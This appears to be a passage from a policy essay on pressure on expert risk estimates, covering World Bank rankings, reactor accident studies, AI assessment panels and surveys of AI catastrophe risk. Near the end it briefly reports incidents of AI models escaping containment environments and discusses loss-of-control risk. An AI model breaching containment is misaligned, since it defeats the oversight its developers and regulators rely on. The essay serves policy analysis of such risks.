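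In October 2017 the Bank was negotiating with its member countries for more capital. China had ranked 78th the year before and had complained repeatedly that its reforms deserved a higher ranking. The final draft ranked it 85th, because similar countries had improved more. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the team to add Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have lifted China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected that idea for political reasons, according to Machen and colleagues, and asked the team to try counting only the better of the two Chinese cities in the data. That change would have raised other countries too.

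A small group on the team then looked for entries that were open to reasonable question and could be changed with the least damage elsewhere, and found three. For one of them, experts disagreed about a Chinese law on secured lending that had no equivalent in other countries, so the team could give China more credit without affecting any other country's score. The three changes raised China's score by nearly one point and its rank by seven places, back to 78th.

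The economic models predict this kind of choice. Countries' scores were so close that a small change experts could defend was enough to alter the rank. An outsider who saw only the published entry on secured lending would have found a judgement within the range of expert opinion. Machen and colleagues could identify the pressure from emails and interviews, which showed that the team had looked for reasons to support a rank it already wanted.

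Georgieva rejected the investigation's findings about her role, according to Devex's *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*. Kim said his staff might have mistaken his wish to know China's rank for an instruction to improve it. The investigators found no proof that he had ordered the changes, and they did not accuse Chinese officials of acting improperly.

Similar problems arose in the 2020 edition, though there was no evidence that the president's office took part. The team altered Saudi Arabia's data so that the country would overtake Jordan on a list of the most improved countries. On a manager's orders, the team also withheld credit for three reforms in Azerbaijan, which lowered that country's score. The manager said he distrusted the Azerbaijani government, but the team's own check had confirmed most of the reforms.

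Staff told the investigators that they feared for their jobs. Some had short-term contracts and would have lost the right to stay in the United States if the Bank had not renewed them. Several rules about when the team could change its data or method were only customs, so nobody could point to a written rule against the manager's decisions. The Bank also sold advice to governments that wanted to improve their economies, which gave it a reason to want its clients to rise in the rankings. The World Bank ended the publication after these reviews.

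Unlike a German bank reporting its own risk, the team judged other countries. But its members worked for an institution that needed something from the countries they ranked, so they had less protection than an independent panel has. The case also shows that a number without legal force can attract strong pressure. It doesn't show how often such pressure occurs, because the investigators examined two editions in which staff had already reported problems.

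### Why outcomes seldom settle toxicity values or catastrophe probabilities

Behn and colleagues could check the banks' estimates because the outcomes for hundreds of thousands of them were known within a year. Toxicity values for long-term exposure cannot be checked this way. For 10,000 people breathing chloroprene at 0.2 micrograms per cubic metre for 70 years, EPA's unit risk implies one extra cancer, and the value Denka proposed implies less than a hundredth of one. About 4,000 of those people would develop cancer anyway, and chance could easily shift that total by 50 in either direction, so counting cases in the town could not show which value was closer to the truth. Studies of workers who breathed much more of a chemical can help, but assessors still have to extrapolate to low exposures, which is often the point in dispute.

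Rare catastrophes pose the opposite problem, because the harm comes in one large event instead of many small ones. Suppose a panel puts the yearly chance of an accident at 1 in 50 and its critics say 1 in 1,000. Fifty years without an accident would happen about 36 percent of the time if the panel were right and 95 percent of the time if the critics were. That record would therefore favour the critics by less than 3 to 1, and officials would have decided about the rule long before. If they had adopted it, the lack of accidents might also mean that it had worked. Reactor accident probabilities are somewhat easier to check, because hundreds of similar plants have run for decades.

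If a bank understates its defaults, a supervisor may notice within a few years, but a panel member who biases an estimate of lifetime cancer risk or the probability of a catastrophe may never face a result that contradicts her. Without outcomes, the remaining check is to have other experts repeat the work without knowing the first answer or who would benefit from a different one. Murrie and colleagues used a version of this test when they gave all the experts the same four offender files, and it works equally well for animal studies.

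## Reactor accident probabilities as a precedent for a catastrophe figure

A nuclear reactor can run for decades without a serious accident and then contaminate a region within days. Regulators have therefore had to work with small probabilities of very large harm since the 1950s, which makes reactors the closest precedent for a published probability of AI catastrophe. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) produced the first official estimates in the United States. It had a conflict of interest because Congress had told it both to promote nuclear power and to regulate its safety.

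### The accident study that the AEC withheld

In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which promised $500 million of government money for claims after a reactor accident, on top of $60 million from private insurers. Scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory had estimated, in a report known as WASH-740, that such an accident could cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) also asked experts how likely this was. Some refused to give a number, according to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016). The AEC settled on a chance of about one in a million for each year that a reactor runs.

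The Act was due to expire in August 1967. In 1964 Chet Holifield, a member of the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC, asked the agency to update the study before requesting an extension. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), a history sponsored by the AEC's successor, describes what followed. Some officials expected better results because newer plants had more safety equipment. But the plants were also much larger, and the Brookhaven team again assumed that the safety equipment would fail. The team estimated as many as 45,000 deaths, $17 billion in damage and significant contamination over 10,000 to 100,000 square kilometres. It soon dropped the death estimate from its draft because the number was so doubtful and would cause such an emotional reaction.

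The Brookhaven scientists also declined to estimate a probability, so the AEC hired Planning Research Corporation. Its analysts first used the operating record of about 1,500 reactor-years. They could be 95 percent sure only that the yearly probability of a catastrophe per reactor was no higher than 1 in 500. At that rate, you would expect three catastrophes in 1,500 reactor-years and have a 5 percent chance of seeing none. A second method, which combined judgement with failure data, gave between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion, according to Wellock's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (2021). AEC staff concluded that the estimates were useless.

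A vague damage estimate suited the AEC best, because the agency now had reasons to want the number to be both high and low. A frightening figure would help opponents of new plants, especially the coal industry. But if Brookhaven assumed that the safety equipment worked, the estimated damage would be so small that nobody would need the Price-Anderson Act.

Clifford Beck, who led the study for the AEC, showed the drafts to a committee of the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry association. Its chairman, Harold Vann, suggested sending Congress a brief statement while other experts re-examined the assumptions. Many delegates at an American Nuclear Society meeting wanted the AEC to abandon the study. Some objections were scientific. William Cottrell of Oak Ridge National Laboratory complained that Brookhaven had left out experiments suggesting that a damaged reactor would release less radioactivity.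 He also applied pressure by warning that the study would harm the prospects of nuclear science.

John Palfrey, one of the AEC's five commissioners, argued for publishing the new study. He told his colleagues that they could hardly call the risk small enough to impose on cities but too large for reactor owners to bear. He lost and went along with the decision. In June 1965 the AEC told Holifield's committee in a two-page letter that major accidents had become less likely but could do "substantially more" damage than the 1957 study had shown. The letter gave no figures. James Ramey, another commissioner, persuaded the editors of a trade journal not to mention the new study, and Palfrey told a campaigner that no new report existed.

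Walker concludes that the AEC's commitment to nuclear development compromised the integrity of its regulation, though he thinks scientists lost no vital insight. Industry and AEC officials influenced what Congress and the public could read, but nobody altered Brookhaven's calculations. The Brookhaven team had already removed the most alarming number itself, much as IPCC authors write their drafts with expected objections in mind.

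### Why the AEC tried again

Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska asked for the 1965 study. The AEC refused but promised him a new one. The accident probability from the new study had at least two official uses before anyone had calculated it. The AEC needed it for licensing, because its environmental statements for new plants left out the worst accidents as too unlikely to consider, and EPA wanted evidence for this. The liability law, Price-Anderson, was also still in dispute. In August 1972 the AEC's chairman told Congress that the new study would provide a basis for recommendations on the law, according to a policy statement that Hendrie (1979), a later chairman of the regulator, sent to Congress.

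The AEC chose an outsider, Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to direct the work, and Saul Levine, an AEC official, ran it day to day. Wellock draws on a notebook in which Tom Murley, an AEC staff member, recorded what senior officials hoped for. The general manager thought the study would "bury" WASH-740. Ramey resisted any estimate of deaths and quipped, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." He also added a section comparing nuclear risks with everyday ones such as car travel. In May 1973 Rasmussen roughly estimated the probability of a core melt with serious health effects at one in a million, and the commissioners let him proceed.

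### Event trees and fault trees

Rasmussen's team had to estimate the probability of an accident that had never happened in a commercial reactor of the type they studied. They calculated it from the probabilities of smaller failures, using two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it. If several parts must all fail, and they fail independently, analysts multiply the probabilities. If any one failure is enough, they add the probabilities, which is accurate when these are small.

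Suppose, with invented numbers, that an emergency cooling system has two pumps, either of which is sufficient, and one power supply that both need. Each pump fails 1 time in 100 and the power supply fails 1 time in 1,000. The fault tree gives:

- Both pumps fail: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001
- The power supply fails: 0.001
- The cooling system fails: 0.0001 + 0.001 = 0.0011

If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, the event tree gives a core melt probability of 0.001 × 0.0011, or about 1 in 900,000 per reactor-year. If the containment building also fails in a tenth of those cases, the probability of a large release is about 1 in 9 million per reactor-year.

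The weak point is the assumption that the pumps fail independently. If a tenth of pump failures have a shared cause, such as a mechanic making the same mistake on both pumps, the probability that both fail rises from 0.0001 to about 0.0011. The probability of a melt nearly doubles, to about 1 in 480,000. In the 1970s, engineers had little data on these common-cause failures.

A company with a stake in the result could use the freedom involved in estimating accident probabilities. General Electric, which sold reactors, put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down when needed at less than 1 in 400 trillion. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the safety advisers of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), put it at about 1 in 1,000 after allowing for single causes that could disable several components at once. Stephen Hanauer, the AEC adviser who had recruited Rasmussen, told his superiors that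 General Electric was using "fake probabilities".

### Core melts and meteorites

The AEC published Rasmussen's draft in August 1974. Congress then abolished the agency and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which published the final version, WASH-1400, in October 1975. WASH-1400 estimated a far higher probability of a core melt than experts had assumed.

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Event | Probability per reactor-year |
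|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Opinions of experts | Major accident | About 1 in 1 million |
| 1965 | Operating record | Catastrophe | At most 1 in 500 |
| 1965 | Judgement and failure data | Major accident | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion |
| 1974 | Event and fault trees, draft | Core melt | 1 in 17,000 |
| 1975 | Event and fault trees, final | Core melt | 1 in 20,000 |

With 100 reactors, a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year implies one melt every 200 years. But Rasmussen's team calculated that most melts would kill nobody, because the containment building would hold back most of the radioactivity. The executive summary of NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) therefore presents nuclear power as very safe. It puts the yearly chance of 100 reactors causing an accident that kills 1,000 people at 1 in a million, the same as the chance of a meteorite doing so. It gives an American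 a yearly chance of 1 in 5 billion of dying in a reactor accident, compared with 1 in 4,000 for a car accident.

These comparisons counted only people who would die soon after an accident. The team estimated that an accident expected once in a million reactor-years would kill fewer than ten people quickly but cause about 170 potentially fatal cancers a year, mostly over the next few decades. If that rate lasted 30 years, the total would be about 5,000, so the graphs left out nearly all the deaths. The summary includes the yearly cancer figure in a later table and explains in a footnote that comparable data did not exist for other hazards.

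Congress was considering an extension of the Price-Anderson liability law at the same time. White House papers in the Ford Library describe an extension bill that would take effect only after Congress had received a report on the unfinished safety study. Two months after the final version of the study appeared, a bill extending the Act to August 1987 was awaiting President Ford's decision (Ford Library, 1975). Lawmakers had formally tied the extension to the study, though the timing does not show that the study decided the vote.

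### The Lewis review

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee responsible for nuclear regulation, complained in 1977 that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty. The NRC responded by appointing seven reviewers, including past critics and past defenders of the study, under the physicist Harold Lewis.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, endorsed the Reactor Safety Study's use of event and fault trees and recommended using them more widely. They could not tell whether the study's core-melt probability was too high or too low, because some assumptions exaggerated the risk and others understated it. The study's team had given operators little credit for improvising during an accident, but had also handled common-cause failures inadequately. Lewis and colleagues were certain that the margins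 of error, which the study's summary gave as a factor of five either way for probabilities, were much too narrow.

Lewis's group judged the summary a poor description of the report it was reviewing, and harshly criticized the earlier peer review. It found the calculations so hard to follow that outsiders could barely check them, and said some NRC staff had developed a "siege mentality" towards critics. It also sympathized with the staff, who had to pick out the serious comments from a mass of others with no analysis behind them. Lewis wrote that the commissioners had never tried to influence his group. One member, Robert Budnitz, had taken a senior post at the NRC the month before the group's own report came out, which makes the group slightly less independent than it looks, though its report was strongly critical of the NRC.

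In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not consider the study's figure for the overall risk of reactor accidents reliable. It instructed staff not to use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision, but let them use the probabilities to compare designs or requirements if they took account of the criticisms. The distinction is reasonable, because an error that affects two designs equally largely cancels out in a comparison but remains in a cost-benefit analysis, which needs the absolute probability.

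### The accident record

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve stuck open, cooling water escaped slowly, and operators, misled by their instruments, shut down pumps they needed. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as major sources of risk when most regulators were worrying about large pipe breaks, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was neglecting this finding. The containment held and little radiation escaped, as the team had predicted for most melts. The team had not foreseen this sequence of events, and had analysed a different reactor design.

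Lewis and colleagues had counted about 300 reactor-years of commercial operation with the largest reactors. If the true rate was 1 melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of a melt in that record was under 2 percent. A single early accident casts doubt on the estimate but could still be bad luck.

The worldwide record is longer, at roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at Rasmussen's rate we would expect about one core melt. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 all melted the cores of large power reactors. If the rate was right, the chance of three or more such accidents is about 8 percent. Chernobyl was a Soviet design that the study did not cover, and without it the chance of two or more is about 26 percent. Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years is a rate of about 1 in 7,000, which is within the factor of five that the team claimed.

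Fukushima also shows why counting is difficult. An earthquake and tsunami led to melts in three reactors there, so counting reactors instead of accidents brings the total to five and the rate to 1 in 4,000, at the edge of the team's range. Lewis and colleagues had doubted the study's conclusion that earthquakes contributed almost nothing to the risk.

The journalist Daniel Ford, quoted in Pearls and Irritations' *The risks of nuclear power*, recalls using the accident numbers in 1982 to forecast another major accident in about three years. The Chernobyl accident happened four years later. One success proves little, but it shows that a crude count can compete with a very elaborate calculation.

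### From a disputed figure to a routine one

The NRC had already decided in principle to keep using the method, and Three Mile Island made the case more urgent. Its staff and contractors began studying earthquakes, fires and human error, which the 1975 study had covered poorly. Companies also produced their own estimates. In 1984 an industry programme concluded that severe accidents were extremely unlikely and would release much less radioactivity than earlier studies had calculated. Bartel describes this as part of an effort to prevent new rules on severe accidents.

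The NRC's replacement for the 1975 study covered five plants, and the agency reviewed it much more thoroughly. The NRC says it published a draft in 1987 and "substantially changed" both the analysis and the report after outside comments. A second draft in 1989 went through two peer reviews. One was by a committee of American and foreign experts, which the agency says it set up because the results would help to implement its policy on severe accidents. The final 1990 version gave results similar to those of 1975 but found the plants somewhat safer.

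By then the NRC had adopted safety goals. Under its 1986 policy, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. With the 1975 summary's figure of 1 in 1,600 a year for all fatal accidents, the goal is about 1 in 1.6 million a year. In practice the agency also uses a benchmark of one damaged core in 10,000 reactor-years. Rasmussen's estimate of 1 in 20,000 meets the benchmark, but his range runs from 1 in 4,000, which does not, to 1 in 100,000.

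Probabilities also decide whether the NRC can order improvements at existing plants. Unless a change is necessary for adequate protection, the agency's "backfit" rule requires a substantial gain in safety that justifies the cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new pump costs $5 million, the plant will run for another 30 years, and a core melt would cost $20 billion. If the pump cuts the yearly chance of a melt by 1 in 100,000, the expected benefit is:

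30 × 0.00001 × $20 billion = $6 million

The NRC could then require the pump. If the cut were 1 in 150,000, the benefit would be $4 million and the NRC could not require it. The threshold is 1 in 120,000, and the uncertainty in such estimates is often much larger than the difference between these figures.

Plant owners can use the same calculations to ask for looser requirements. Under its 1998 guidance, the NRC generally treats an increase in the chance of core damage of less than 1 in a million a year as very small. The owner usually does the calculation, just as German banks estimated their own borrowers' defaults. In 2004 the NRC published separate guidance on whether an owner's analysis is good enough for this purpose. Under its 1995 policy, staff are also to use probabilities alongside older safety rules, such as requirements for several independent barriers, which limits the effect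 of any one number.

The harm in these calculations is now in dispute as well as the probability. In May 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14300, which requires the NRC to finish rewriting its regulations within 18 months and to reconsider its assumption that the harm from radiation is proportional to the dose, however small. Much of the estimated harm from a reactor accident comes from small doses to large numbers of people. If the NRC decided that such doses were harmless, many safety improvements would look less worthwhile even though accidents were just as likely. EPA's proposal to treat low levels of formaldehyde as free of cancer risk would have a similar effect.

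### Did the consequences distort the figures or improve them?

Historians have drawn two lessons from the record of reactor accident estimates. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) traces the 1975 study's troubles to the AEC's role as a promoter of nuclear power. *Book Review*, an essay on Wellock's later history *Safe Enough?*, concludes from the book that regulation improved largely through better measurement of risk.

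The evidence of distortion is strongest for publication and presentation. The AEC hid the 1965 damage estimate, and Ramey's section comparing nuclear risks with everyday ones became the summary that the NRC later disowned. There is less evidence that anyone distorted the core-melt probability, which disappointed the agency that had paid for it. Wellock contrasts the draft's 1 in 17,000 with the 1 in a million that Rasmussen had offered in 1973, but Rasmussen's figure was for melts with serious health effects. The final study put the probability of an accident that would quickly kill ten or more people at 1 in 3 million, which was lower than the commissioners had been promised. That favourable result may have been reached honestly, but it depended on models of weather, evacuation and radiation injury that were hard to check. Lewis and colleagues wanted the NRC to improve those models substantially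 before using them in regulation.

There is also evidence that the frequency estimates improved. Budnitz said in 2015 that the study had missed no important accident sequence and that its frequencies were "more or less right". He had worked on both the review and the NRC's later research, so he is not a neutral judge, but the accident record roughly supports him on the frequencies. Analysts could improve the estimates because the trees are made up of failures of pumps, valves and operators, which happen often enough to provide data every year even when no core melts.

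High stakes also produced much of the scrutiny. Udall objected to the 1975 study because people were using it to argue that reactors were safe, and the NRC wanted the 1990 study reviewed because it would affect policy. In 1965 the stakes were just as high, but the AEC showed its drafts to the industry and kept them from the public. By 1978 the regulator no longer promoted nuclear power, the calculations were in print, and the reviewers included critics. These changes explain the better outcome more convincingly than the passage of time does.

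The most important figures today are the plant owners' own, which are harder to judge. Researchers could test them as Behn and colleagues tested the banks, by checking whether owners estimate lower failure rates for the same pump or valve when a lower rate would get them a looser requirement.

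## What AI assessment panels publish and how far it binds anyone

The US nuclear regulator could commission an estimate of accident probability and then decide how to use it. No government has a comparable official figure for artificial intelligence, but three international expert groups now assess the risks of the most capable systems: a United Nations panel, the team behind the International AI Safety Report, and a panel that advises the European Commission. The first two inform governments, but their findings are not binding. The third can prompt an official investigation of a company's model, though it reports suspicions rather than probabilities.

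### The UN's panel of 40

The UN set up its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel reviews existing research and publishes one report a year, which must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. It can also publish shorter briefs on single themes. Military uses of AI are outside its remit. Governments adopted these terms without a vote.

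UN member states voted on the panel's members. The Secretary-General ran an open call, which drew more than 2,600 candidates according to *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. He proposed 40 people for three-year terms, no more than two of them with the same nationality or affiliation. Each had to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, but the resolution does not bar people with conflicts from membership.

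On 12 February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote on the list of panel members, and the Assembly approved it by 117 to 2. Paraguay cast the other vote against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records the American delegate's complaint that the panel was a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should not try to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, alleging close ties to Russian institutions and a state-owned bank. China, which voted in favour, wanted the panel to make capacity-building a core issue.

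Britain urged the panel's members to agree on how to write reports and handle disagreements, which the resolution had left open, and to publish the procedure. The resolution also doesn't provide for governments to approve the text, unlike the IPCC's line-by-line approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* attributes these gaps to a dispute in the negotiations, where its author, Tony Oweke, represented 134 developing countries. Those countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel and more say in nominating experts, but richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Unable to agree on detailed rules, governments settled for a vague resolution.

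Governments still have some influence over the panel. Its co-chairs appear before the General Assembly up to twice a year to hear member states' views. The Assembly may also decide whether the panel continues, during a review in the session that opens in September 2027. The first full report is due before a UN meeting on AI governance in New York that May, so governments could be deciding the panel's future soon after reading the report. Panel members who want it to survive have a reason to avoid offending governments needlessly, even though delegates cannot change the text of its reports. The panel also depends on voluntary contributions, which the resolution invites from companies as well as governments, provided the amounts are public.

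The panel first met on 3 March 2026 and released a preliminary report on 1 July. The report covers seven subjects, from the likely course of AI research to child safety, and its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the panel, said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to the United Nations (2026). The UN's announcement gives no probability. Bengio's statement would be equally true if the chance were 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000, so an official could not put it into a cost-benefit analysis.

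### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report is older than the UN panel. Governments that met at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 asked for it, and the second full edition appeared in February 2026. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated a representative to an advisory panel. More than 100 experts contributed, and the independent experts led by Bengio had "full discretion" over the content.

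A government's nominee can therefore argue for a change to a draft but cannot insist on one. Governments also lose something, because a minister who dislikes the Safety Report can disown it as its authors' work, which is harder to do with an approved IPCC summary. Authors with full discretion may still soften a passage because they expect an objection, as some IPCC authors appear to have done.

Australia's Department of Industry, in its summary *International AI safety report 2026*, describes the report as evidence for policymakers that makes no specific policy recommendations. The summary gives three possible paths for AI up to 2030, in which progress slows or stops, continues at its present rate, or accelerates dramatically, without giving their probabilities. The first full edition, published in January 2025, described in words how experts disagreed about losing control of AI. Some thought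 it implausible, others thought it likely, and others considered it a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm would be so severe.

Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the EU panel. If all three reached the same conclusion, their agreement should count for less than three independent opinions. The overlap also helps critics, because an attack on his judgement would cast some doubt on all three bodies.

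### The EU panel and its qualified alerts

The EU's scientific panel of 60 experts is the clearest case of an AI panel whose findings have legal consequences. It was set up under the AI Act, which regulates general-purpose models, the kind that can perform many tasks and underlie products such as ChatGPT. The panel advises the AI Office, the European Commission department that enforces those rules, and can send it a formal warning called a qualified alert.

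An alert can lead to an evaluation of a company's model in four steps:

1. The panel has "reason to suspect" either that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at the level of the EU, or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the alert must set out the facts and the reasons.
2. A simple majority of the members votes for it. With 60 members, that means at least 31.
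3. The AI Office has two weeks to assess the alert. If it asks for more information, the two weeks do not start until the information arrives.
4. The office either closes the alert or tells the AI Board, which represents the EU's member states, and uses its powers. It can demand documents, evaluate the model or request changes.

To evaluate a model, the Commission can request access to it, including its source code, and a company that refuses risks a fine (European Commission, *Article 92*). An alert can also lead the Commission to classify a model as posing systemic risk (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026). The law presumes that a model is in this class if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. Developers of models in this class have to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

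The AI Office must consider an alert but doesn't have to act on it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which contains the panel's rules, doesn't require the office to explain why it has closed an alert. In this respect an alert is weaker than the advice of EPA's clean air committee. The regulation does require an explanation when a third of the panel's members ask the office to obtain documents from a company and it refuses. The office can evaluate a model without an alert.

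The members have to agree only on whether there is reason to suspect a risk, not on how likely the harm is. The number of votes decides whether there is an alert, and the economic models would predict the most pressure when the vote is close. If 33 members supported an alert, a company could prevent it by changing three minds, but if 50 did, it would have to change 20.

The EU panel's conflict-of-interest rules are stricter than the UN panel's. EU panel members cannot work for an AI provider during their two-year term, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Commission publishes their declarations of interests. Four of the UN panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

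The EU's ban covers only the term of office. Miles Brundage, an American member, worked at OpenAI until 2024. The law on the FDA's tobacco committee also covered the preceding 18 months. The EU's rule on contracts could be hard to apply to organisations that test models before release, because they usually need the developer's permission and often sign agreements to get it. Excluding everyone with such an agreement would remove many of the people who know the models best.

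The Commission chooses the panel's members, can renew their terms, appoints the chair on the panel's recommendation and, after consulting the chair, picks who does each task. But the rules on dismissal mention only members who resign, lose their independence or breach confidentiality, which gives members more protection than those of the US Preventive Services Task Force have. The Commission also has a subtler influence through pay. It pays members for tasks that the AI Office has requested, but the rules provide no fee for alerts, which members can prepare on their own initiative at any time.

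In July 2025 the Commission intended to use the panel's alerts to monitor AI models until its own full powers began in August 2026, according to *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025). It did not announce the panel's members until 1 June 2026, so the panel could not send alerts for ten of the twelve months before those powers began.

The panel's first substantial work followed incidents in which AI models escaped the environments meant to contain them. It held a special meeting on loss of control on 9 October 2026. It then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The office asked about every containment breach, any effects on the EU, and what the companies had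 changed since.

No qualified alert had been publicly reported by the panel's meeting on 23 November, and the Commission's account of that meeting mentions none. This is weak evidence that members are reluctant to issue one, because the AI Office was already questioning the companies and an alert might not become public. The Commission must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, though it can withhold business secrets, and the rules do not mention publishing alerts. The panel was still deciding the scope of its first work on cyber risk, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, and its public record includes no probability of catastrophe.

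### Published estimates of catastrophe

The best-known probabilities come from academic surveys and forecasting projects, which have no official role. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) is a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good forecasting record. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a weeks-long debate between a small group of forecasters who were worried about AI and another group who were sceptical.

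| Respondents | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Human inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 10% |
| AI specialists, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
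| AI specialists, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.1% |
| Worried forecasters, 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% |
| Sceptical forecasters, 2023 | AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% |

The wording of the question makes a large difference. Researchers asked about extinction or disempowerment from losing control of AI gave a median twice as high as those asked about extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, although the general risk includes the specific one and so cannot be less likely. Grace's team put the questions to different people, so no individual's answers had to be inconsistent. Naming a specific cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. A government that used one of these medians would be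 relying on the question's wording as well as the researchers' opinions.

The median also doesn't show how widely the answers varied. The average answer to the general question was about 16 percent, three times the median, because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the question, between 38 and 51 percent of the researchers put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more. About 15 percent of the people Grace's team contacted took part, and those with strong views on the risk may have been more likely to reply.

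The tournament participants exchanged arguments for months and still ended far apart, as did the two groups in the later project. The worried group's final median was more than 160 times the sceptics', about as wide a gap as the one between Denka's unit risk for chloroprene and EPA's. But EPA and Denka both worked from animal experiments that the other side could reanalyse. The forecasters had no comparable data, so a critic has less to check.

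Some of the apparent disagreement comes from the definitions. In the tournament, the specialists' median estimate was four times higher for AI killing a tenth of humanity than for AI causing extinction. "Disempowerment" is even looser, since people could survive it and dispute whether it had happened. All three projects also collected their answers by 2023, before the containment failures that the EU panel has been examining.

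### Disputes over the panels so far

The documented disputes mostly concern who sits on a panel and whether it should exist. The United States began opposing the UN panel before the panel had written anything, so this opposition was not an attempt to change a finding. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) relays a Politico report that President Trump has called existential risk from AI a "hoax". He made the remark publicly and was not asking anything of an assessor, but American scientists can infer from it how their government would receive a high estimate. The EU, meanwhile, supports a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety.

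Political bargaining affected the membership of the EU panel. Zenner (2025), an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, writes in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that the Commission needed the member states' approval for the panel's rules, and that they used it to obtain national quotas. Each EU country gets at least one seat if it has a qualified applicant, no country gets more than three, and four-fifths of the members must come from the EU and a few associated countries. Zenner doubted that the smallest states could all supply a specialist in advanced AI, and he wanted more people who had tested models independently.

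All 27 EU countries have a member on the European Commission's list, and ten members are from countries outside the EU and its associates. The quotas shaped the list but did not keep out people like Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. The member states wanted representation, and nothing suggests that they wanted a particular conclusion about AI. But nationality quotas leave less room to select for expertise.

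Governments have more direct control over their own testing institutes, which examine new models and report what they can do. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Both governments changed what their institutes would study, and problems that the institutes stop looking for will go unreported even if nobody interferes with their results.

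No party in these episodes tried to change a particular sentence or probability in an assessment. That fits the economic models, since the bodies have published no catastrophe figure that a law turns into a cost. It is also early, as the EU panel is less than six months old and the UN panel has published one preliminary report. The papers on EPA's 2023 meeting with formaldehyde producers took about three years to come out, so any private attempts to influence the AI panels may not be known yet.

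## Whether an AI catastrophe figure in cost-benefit analysis would bring the same pressure

No AI panel has published a probability of catastrophe, and no government appears to have justified a rule with one. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, reported that no public cost-benefit assessment had tried to value the regulation of hostile or misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Any forecast of whether such a figure would draw pressure therefore relies on cases involving chemicals, reactors and banks, and it depends heavily on what officials would do with the number.

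### Proposals to use a figure

Phillips-Robins, writing for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), wants US agencies to send the White House a yearly plan on the catastrophic risks in their fields. Each plan would include experts' estimates of how likely and how large the harm is, and how uncertain those estimates are. He also wants agencies to apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to rules that affect such risks.

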